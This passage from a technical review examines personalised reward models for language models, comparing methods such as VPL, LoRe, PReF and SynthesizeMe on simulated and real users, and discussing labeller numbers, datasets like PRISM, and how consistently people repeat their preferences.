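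If sources are unrelated to the ten features, Priya's choices will look noisy. If sources account for a fifth of the variation in how much she likes different responses, the reward model would rank only about 85% of pairs the way she would, even with perfect weights on the ten features. If they account for half the variation, the figure falls to 75%. Both figures assume that score gaps are normally distributed. More labels from Priya won't raise these limits while the features stay fixed.

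Robotics researchers ran into this problem earlier because they often wrote the features by hand. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the choice of features limits which reward functions a robot can learn. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) notes that distinguishing drivers' preferences may require a more expressive set of features, and proposes learning extra ones from comparisons. For language models, learning extra features would mean collecting more labels from many users, because a feature is much harder to learn than a weight.

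Adding features in advance also has a drawback, because each one adds another weight to learn for every new user. With 40 labels per simulated user, PReF gained little from more than six features. Barreto and colleagues' method needed at least 32 features to stay accurate when their simulated users disagreed most. Those users had 13 separate likes and dislikes, so the right number of features probably depends on how varied the users are.

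An ordinary reward model may miss the features that matter for personalisation. If half the labellers like long answers and half dislike them, their labels cancel out and the model learns to ignore length. Barreto and colleagues tested this by refitting the last layer of a reward model, trained without distinguishing between people, to ten labels from each new user. The refitted models were no more accurate than the original.

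That test doesn't prove the information was missing, because the last layer of a language model normally has thousands of weights, far too many for ten labels to set. Bose and colleagues also started with an ordinary reward model, but they used labels from many identified people to reduce its 4,096 numbers to a few features, which improved accuracy for new users. An ordinary reward model may therefore keep some information that people disagree about but that one user's labels are too few to extract.

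### How many people should supply the shared labels

If the goal is to serve new users, a developer should spread a fixed number of labels over as many people as practical. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a reward model's loss on its training data can differ from its loss across all users. Leaving out a smaller term, it is

√(2 log(2/δ) × (W/n + B) / m)

m is the number of people, n is the number of labels from each, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. W measures how much the loss varies across one person's labels, and B measures how much the average loss varies across people. More labels per person reduce only the W term, so with 20 labellers the limit never reaches zero, however many comparisons they make.

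The table shows three ways to collect 10,000 labels, assuming that W is nine times as large as B:

| People | Labels from each | Limit, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.30 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in the number of people. A single label also gives very little information about how a person weighs ten features, so collecting a few labels from each of many people is probably better than collecting one from each, even though one label per person minimises the formula. In the early RLHF datasets, by contrast, a few workers supplied most of the labels. That may be enough to learn a shared idea of quality, but it covers few of the ways in which users differ.

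Barreto and colleagues found that accuracy for new users rose with the number of people in the training data. They also point out that personalisation can be a disadvantage. If everyone has the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between people has more to learn for no benefit, so it may need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

### What the methods have achieved

Two other methods give the user's choices to a neural network instead of fitting weights. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder that summarises a user's labelled comparisons as a short list of numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts the user's past choices in the prompt of a language model trained to use them. Neither method needs any training for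 a new user.

The table lists the main results for new users or, for variational preference learning (VPL), new sets of answers. The win rate is how often the real or simulated user prefers the personalised response, so 50% would mean no benefit.

| Method | Users | Labels from each | Without personalisation | With personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, Poddar and colleagues | Two simulated types | 2 to 8 | 49.8% accuracy | 74.8% accuracy |
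| VPL, four types | Four simulated types | 2 to 8 | 53.5% accuracy | 61.5% accuracy |
| Reward features, Barreto and colleagues | 500 simulated | 10 | Lower, but shown only on a chart | About 70% accuracy |
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% accuracy | 93.3% accuracy |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 real labellers | 50 | 64.3% accuracy | 66.7% accuracy |
| LoRe, PRISM conversations | 643 real people | About 4 | 61.0% accuracy | 71.0% accuracy |
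| PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues | 28 real volunteers | 15 | GPT-4o's usual response | 67% win rate |
| FSPO, Singh and colleagues | Up to 1,500 simulated | A few | Unpersonalised model | 87% win rate |
| FSPO, human study | Real people | A few | Unpersonalised model | 70% win rate |

The rows suggest that a few labels can help, though how much they help depends heavily on whether the users are real or simulated. The users and the difficulty of the pairs differ too much between rows to rank the methods.

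### Why simulated users are easier

In the VPL experiment, one type of user preferred the more helpful response and the other preferred the more honest one. One reliable answer to the right question is enough to tell them apart, so the task was closer to sorting people into known groups than to learning an individual's taste. Poddar and colleagues also removed the pairs on which the types agreed, so a single reward model was bound to score close to 50%. This made the gain of 25 points much larger than it would be on a normal mixture of pairs. With four types, the gain fell to 8 points.

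Singh and colleagues observe that N answers to A-or-B questions can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Barreto and colleagues simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. Ten labels can sort these into at most 1,024 groups, even if the questions are perfectly chosen, so the 70% accuracy came from partial knowledge of each user.

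Bose and colleagues built their simulated users by mixing the scores of ten public reward models in different proportions. LoRe assumes the same structure, a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, so it could represent everything these users cared about. The pairs were also easy, because each compared a user's favourite of eight responses with their least favourite. Personalisation added 6.9 points when most users' preferences followed just one of the ten reward models, and 3.0 points when their preferences were more evenly mixed and a single model already reached 93.1%.

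Real users will also make mistakes. To test the effect, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the answers given to their encoder. VPL still beat a single reward model when a quarter of the answers were wrong, and longer lists of answers made it more resistant to errors. With half the answers reversed, VPL did no better than the single model because the list contained no information.

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how the benefit grows with the number of labels. They had GPT-4o play 84 users, each with two traits such as a liking for formal or humorous responses. They compared PReF with VPL and with PAL, which represents each user as an ideal point and scores responses by their distance from it:

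| Labels from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper calls these percentages win rates in one place and a measure of how well each method predicts choices in another, so they are best used to compare methods. For PReF, the first doubling of the labels added 6 points and the second added 2, which is within the margin of error. Barreto and colleagues also found that more labels helped only slightly with their larger sets of features.

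Gains slowed much earlier here than in experiments on general reward models, where each doubling of the data kept adding about the same amount. PReF learned only eight weights per user in this test. Once those are roughly right, further improvement has to come from better features, and a single user's labels don't change the features. Shenfeld and colleagues found that adding training data for the features kept improving accuracy.

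VPL stopped improving after ten labels, and Bose and colleagues also found that its summary of a user hardly changed as they added labels. VPL's encoder has to learn in advance how to interpret long lists of choices, whereas fitting weights uses every new label directly. VPL nearly matched PReF here, but in Bose and colleagues' test with 1,000 simulated users it was no better than a single reward model. Each paper's own method came first or tied for first in its comparisons, as usually happens when researchers tune their own method and set up the others themselves.

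### Results with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. PReF used the first 15 choices to learn the person's weights, and the other 15 tested whether the person preferred a personalised response to GPT-4o's usual one. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

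That margin is about twice what 420 independent choices would give, which suggests the benefit varied a lot between people. Some volunteers chose the personalised response almost every time, while others had almost no preference. The features came from the simulated users with seven pairs of opposite traits, such as formal and informal. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the features may not have covered what the indifferent volunteers cared about, as with Priya and her sources.

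The 67% may also include a benefit unrelated to personalisation. The personalised response was always a revision of GPT-4o's usual one, picked from a large pool of revisions. If volunteers in general liked livelier or shorter writing, revisions picked for the average volunteer would also have won some of these comparisons. The study didn't test revisions picked that way. FSPO's 70% win rate is also against an unpersonalised model, so it may include the same benefit.

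LoRe's results on real people use a fairer baseline, a single reward model trained on the same labels. For one test, Bose and colleagues took 40 of the workers who had labelled OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They learned the features from 20 of them and used 50 labels from each of the other 20 to fit personal weights:

| Labels from each of the first 20 workers | Single reward model | LoRe | Difference |
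|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 66.2% | 6.2 points |
| 150 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 points |

With another 1,000 shared labels in total, the single model made up more than half of its disadvantage. The workers had made about 4,000 comparisons each on average, so the experiment used only a small part of the available data. A single model trained on more of it might have made up the rest. The workers also followed the same instructions from OpenAI, which would have reduced the differences between them.

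The gain was much larger on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various language models. Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training comparisons per person on average, yet LoRe was 10 points more accurate than a single reward model for people outside the training data. PAL nearly matched LoRe for people in the training data (70.8% against 71.0%) but scored only 59.0% for new people.

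Surprisingly, four labels on PRISM helped more than 50 labels on Reddit summaries. PRISM's participants chose their own subjects and probably differed more from one another than paid workers following a rulebook. But four answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, so some of the gain may come from LoRe learning better features for everyone. Accuracy for new users rose as Bose and colleagues added labels, so the personal labels contributed something. A comparison with a version that gives every new user the average weights would show how much they contributed.

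These methods need only a few labels from each new user, but they still rely on a lot of preference data overall. The LoRe experiments on real people used only 2,000 to 3,000 shared labels, although they relied on a reward model that Skywork had released with a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Barreto and colleagues started from a training set of about 61,000 pairs, and Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences.

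### Choosing questions for one user

When the features are fixed, personalising a reward model only requires estimating a handful of weights. A system that can ask only 15 questions should avoid asking about the same quality every time. For a general reward model, developers choose comparisons that improve its scores across all kinds of responses.

After each answer, PReF refits the user's weights and finds the combination of features that their answers so far reveal least about. It then produces two responses that differ as much as possible in that combination, and the user chooses between them. If Priya has answered three questions about length and none about humour, the next pair might be a serious answer and a funny one of similar length. PReF gives less weight to past answers it could have predicted.

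In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. At two minutes per comparison, this would save a real user about 50 minutes. PReF also chose the 15 learning questions in the volunteer study, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not give a second group random questions, so the study can't confirm the saving. Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions halved the number needed with VPL in simulated tasks, such as guiding a robot to a user's preferred location, but they did not test this on language.

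The user also has to notice the difference a question is meant to test. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this in robotics, where a person's earlier teaching may leave the importance of some features unclear. The robot identifies these features, then uses that knowledge both as a starting assumption and to direct the person's attention when asking for a preference. Directing attention might also help with long texts, where a reader choosing between two answers could easily overlook the property being tested.

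Good questions can't make up for missing features, because PReF selects questions based only on uncertainty about the features it has. Priya would never get a question about sources. A few random pairs could reveal the problem if her choices are much less predictable than the fitted weights imply, although with 15 labels a missing feature would be hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency.

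### Using a written profile or past choices instead

The simplest form of personalisation is to put information about the user in the prompt. A reward model might need several comparisons to infer what a user can write in one sentence, such as "Keep it short and tell me when I'm wrong." The user can also read and change that instruction, which is harder with a list of weights.

Each PRISM participant wrote instructions of this kind, which Shenfeld and colleagues compared with PReF. GPT-4o simulated the participants, using profiles that included the instructions and details such as age, religion and values. Responses written with the instructions in the prompt beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time with five labels and 80.2% with ten.

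Knowing the user better may explain only part of this difference, because PReF also searches for responses with a high reward, while prompting only requests them. PReF's win rate on these users was about 10% higher than that of a single reward model for everyone, which implies a win rate of around 70% for the single model. Optimising for the average user therefore seems to have beaten the written instructions too. A fairer test would put the instructions in the prompt and use a reward model to choose among the responses.

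Barreto and colleagues put ten of a simulated user's past choices in a prompt and asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o which of two new responses the user would prefer. Both models did no better than chance, while the method with fitted weights reached about 70% accuracy from the same ten choices. The simulated users may have been unusually hard to understand, because they could prefer an answer for its number of adverbs, which hardly any real person does. Both models also date from 2024, and current ones might find more of the pattern.

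FSPO's results suggest that training can teach a model to use such examples. Singh and colleagues showed their model a few choices by one synthetic user, trained it on another comparison by the same user, and repeated this across many users. In one version, the model writes a description of the user, such as "family-oriented", and then uses it to answer. They found that the training carried over to real people only if the synthetic users were varied and each one was consistent. They had models rewrite vague user descriptions until each implied a clear preference, so the synthetic users were probably more consistent than many real people.

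## What data from real individuals show about personalisation

When real people supply the labels, personalised reward models have usually done little better than a single model trained on everyone's choices, and several have done worse. The main exception is the ten-point gain that Bose and colleagues reported on PRISM. Most of the other large gains come from simulated users, who are easier to predict than people.

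### How simulated users differ from real ones

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. The preferences in two of the datasets come from simulated users, and those in the third come from the five workers who labelled the most Reddit summaries for OpenAI.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs on which anyone disagreed | Pairs on which at least 30% disagreed with the majority | How often each user agreed with the majority |
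|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51% to 59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33% to 93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81% to 87% |

The simulated users always give the same answer to the same question, and they are easy to model for the same reasons as the users in the VPL and LoRe experiments. P-SOUPS users differ only in three either-or traits, such as whether they prefer expert or simple language, and Personal-LLM users are themselves reward models.

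Personalisation could improve predictions much less for the Reddit workers, because a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right for each of them at least 81% of the time. Some of that agreement is automatic, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five had judged every pair at random, each would still have matched the majority 69% of the time.

Basing simulated users on real people's profiles doesn't solve the problem. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the PRISM participants, but another model had already rewritten responses to suit particular profiles, so the response pairs tended to differ in the ways the profiles described.

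In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of role-play predicts real choices. They had 530 people talk to four models and rank them, then gave GPT-4o each person's profile and asked it to rank the same four conversations. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When GPT-4o held its own conversations with the models before ranking them, the figure fell to 32.3%.

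Averaged over everyone, the simulated rankings correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (0.98 and 0.99). A simulator can therefore be right about which model people like best overall but wrong about most individuals, which makes it a poor test of personalisation. The simulated users also chose less varied subjects than the real ones and often repeated details from their profiles word for word. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators, some trained on human behaviour, may do better than GPT-4o with a simple prompt.

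### What PRISM and newer datasets contain

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The British and American groups, of about 300 people each, roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The whole sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

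The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 language models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at a time. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, an average of about 5 conversations and 46 ratings per person.

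Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities in a model were to them. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. These general opinions correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular replies.

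PRISM can't show how often two people would disagree about the same replies, because only one person rated each set. Other datasets have several judges per pair. *Diverging Preferences* reports that judges disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Some of those disagreements will come from mistakes rather than differences in taste.

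PRISM's replies may also be too alike to reveal some differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between responses written to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the usual English responses of 21 language models matched the values of only 41% of people. When the researchers sampled four responses to an everyday prompt normally, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. People who want such a response can't show it if they are never offered one, however many choices they make. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised the 15% figure to 60%.

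Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which 3,603 people made 233,319 choices, each among four responses. The median person made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, but this is still far below the 500 comparisons that a separate reward model needed for one simulated user. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses.

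### Shared and personalised models on the same people

The most useful comparison so far is PersonalRewardBench, from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built it from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, keeping only people with at least five pairs of responses, questions on which personal taste seemed to matter, and pairs on which five language models disagreed. This left about 720 PRISM participants, with a median of 22 pairs each, and 131 Chatbot Arena visitors, with a median of 7. The selection should favour personalisation because it removes pairs with an obvious winner, but it may also keep many pairs on which people choose almost at random.

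The table gives accuracy for people outside the main training group, with 95% margins of error. Group preference optimisation (GPO) uses a small extra network to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones. In SynthesizeMe, the researchers' own method, a language model writes a description of the person from their past choices. For the last row, the researchers added that description to the shared reward model's input.

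| Method | PRISM, 3 billion parameters | PRISM, 8 billion | Chatbot Arena, 3 billion | Chatbot Arena, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward model | 61.7% ± 1.7 | 64.3% ± 1.7 | 69.0% ± 5.3 | 68.3% ± 5.5 |
| GPO | 55.3% ± 1.3 | 56.5% ± 1.2 | 53.9% ± 4.1 | 56.7% ± 4.1 |
| VPL | 58.3% ± 1.8 | 58.2% ± 1.8 | 56.7% ± 5.8 | 54.9% ± 5.7 |
| PAL | 56.8% ± 1.8 | 54.2% ± 1.7 | 60.6% ± 5.6 | 56.7% ± 5.8 |
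| Shared model with a SynthesizeMe description | 61.5% ± 1.8 | 63.1% ± 1.7 | 69.0% ± 5.5 | 67.3% ± 5.5 |

The shared model beat GPO, VPL and PAL in every column. However, it could learn from the unfiltered datasets (about 43,500 training examples for PRISM), whereas the filtered PRISM data has only 16,705 pairs in total, so the result doesn't show that the other methods would lose with equal data. It still suggests that a developer with tens of thousands of labels from many people should train a shared model on all of them before trying to personalise.

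The last row is a fairer test, because both versions of the shared model learned from the same data. The description made almost no difference. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it added 0.5 points on PRISM and 0.7 on Chatbot Arena, well within the margins of error.

SynthesizeMe helped more when a language model acted as the judge without any training on preference data. On Chatbot Arena, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter judge rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison from a user, from 2 to 15. The results for different numbers of comparisons come from different groups of users, since only the most active users had 15. With all its personal information, the judge reached 62.0%, well below the 71.5% of a shared reward model of the same size.

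These results are hard to reconcile with Bose and colleagues' ten-point gain on PRISM. Bose and colleagues trained their single reward model on only a few thousand PRISM labels, so it was probably a weaker baseline, and they selected pairs differently from Ryan and colleagues. Ryan and colleagues did not test LoRe, so its advantage could also be real.

Training a separate model for each person works badly with so few labels. In *EXACT* (2026), researchers trained a separate reward model for each of ten PRISM participants, using about 20 pairs per person. Average accuracy was 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% with three different starting models. Dong and colleagues found that separate reward models were a strong baseline, but their users supplied far more labels. The best method they tested, which learns from everyone while keeping a separate representation of each user, improved on separate models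 by up to 6%. They also found that personalisation could lower scores on safety and reasoning tests by as much as 20%.

Some personalisation benchmarks do not measure individual choices. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), each pair has one response written to follow a list of the user's requirements and one written to violate it. This tests whether a reward model can apply known requirements, but not whether it can infer what a person wants from their choices. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) uses human ratings of personalised responses. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with them. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, and the researchers argue that ideally the user should judge the responses.

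### What 20 test comparisons can show

Someone who makes 40 comparisons might provide 20 for learning and 20 for testing. If the model's true accuracy for that person is 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percentage points. A 95% range runs from roughly 50% to 90%, so the test can barely distinguish a useful model from guessing. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 525 test comparisons from the same person.

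An average over many people is much more precise than an estimate for one person. With 400 people and 20 comparisons each, the standard error of the average is about half a percentage point if the comparisons are independent. Researchers therefore need much less data from each person to learn whether personalisation helps on average than to learn which people it helps.

Small tests also make people look more different than they are. Suppose a model is exactly 70% accurate for everyone. With 20 test comparisons per person, its measured accuracy would be 60% or less for 23% of people and 80% or more for 24%. A chart of these results would suggest that the model works well for some people and poorly for others, even though all the variation is due to chance.

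Estimates of how much people's tastes differ can depend on the method used. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranks language models separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores, which is almost no agreement, but 0.43 with Elo ratings calculated from the same people's votes. The gap must therefore come from the method, and a ranking based on one person's votes is likely to be noisy with either method.

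### Personalised models judged by their own users

*PRISM-X* is the strongest test of personalisation with real people. Its 530 participants had all taken part in PRISM about two years earlier. The researchers used PRISM to train two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short code for each person. The participants compared these two versions, the original model, and a Llama model that had a description of the participant in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

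| Model | Chosen as the best first reply | Average rating out of 100, relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a code for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the person in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from other people's labels. When participants chose one of the two trained models, they picked the personalised one rather than the pooled one 53% of the time. By a similar calculation, they picked the pooled model over the original 56% of the time. The difference between the trained models was borderline significant for first replies, and their rankings did not differ significantly after longer conversations.

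Some of the benefit of training was unrelated to individual taste. The trained models wrote longer replies, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a reply being chosen by about 1.6. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model still had a significant advantage over the original model, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. This is some evidence that personalisation itself helped. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly, because people with different tastes tend to ask about different things.

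Written descriptions did poorly mostly because the model that used them gave the shortest replies. The researchers warn that they used small models and simple prompts, and that stronger models would probably make better use of the information.

Personalisation doesn't always help, even with stronger models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories and one without. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer that used their memories 38.7% of the time and the one that didn't 41.9% of the time, and otherwise rated them about the same. When the instructions told the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

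The researchers then trained a small reward model to predict these choices from twelve features, such as whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the person. It was right on 72.8% of 291 pairs with a clear preference, compared with an average of 58.8% for existing reward models that also had access to the memories. The model used the same weights for everyone, and the people in each test group supplied no training labels. Knowing when people in general welcome personal information may therefore be more useful than a few labels from each user. However, nine of the twelve features described general qualities of the response, so some of the gain may be unrelated to memory.

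### How consistently people repeat a choice

Dong and colleagues point out that the possible benefit of personalisation lies between the accuracy of a shared model and the consistency of each person's own choices. Ten participants in the memory study returned after three days and judged the same pairs again:

| Strength of the first preference | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
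| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With 75 comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, or more if the ten people differed in how consistent they were. The figure may also slightly understate how consistently people choose between A and B, because a second answer of "about the same" did not count as a repeat.

If people repeat 68% of their choices, a perfect model of each person would predict those choices with between 68% and 80% accuracy, by the same reasoning that gives the ceiling for pairs of labellers. The shared 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% on PRISM, so personalisation could add between 4 and 16 points. This estimate is rough because the repeat rate and the model's score come from different people and different kinds of comparisons.

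Inconsistency also raises the number of labels needed. At the upper end of that range, a person picks their generally preferred response 80% of the time. Averaging out the noise would then take about 2.8 times as many labels as a perfectly consistent simulated user would need.

People can be inconsistent in their preferences within minutes. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations one after the other, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar cases they rated. The replies were similar but not identical, so some of the differences in score may have been justified.

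People may form some preferences only when asked for them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. This suggests that many choices between unfamiliar texts rest on weak preferences, which more labels would not strengthen. It doesn't show that the original choices were random, since other participants missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

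General preferences appear to be much more stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions they had written for AI models two years earlier, 92% agreed that the text still reflected what they wanted, and fewer than half chose to edit it. People may be inclined to approve of their own words, however. In that time, the share who used language models every day had grown from 5.3% to 32.3%. The personalised model's small advantage also came from two-year-old ratings, so those ratings still had some value. None of these studies asked people to repeat the same comparisons after months or years, which would show how quickly a person's old labels go out of date.
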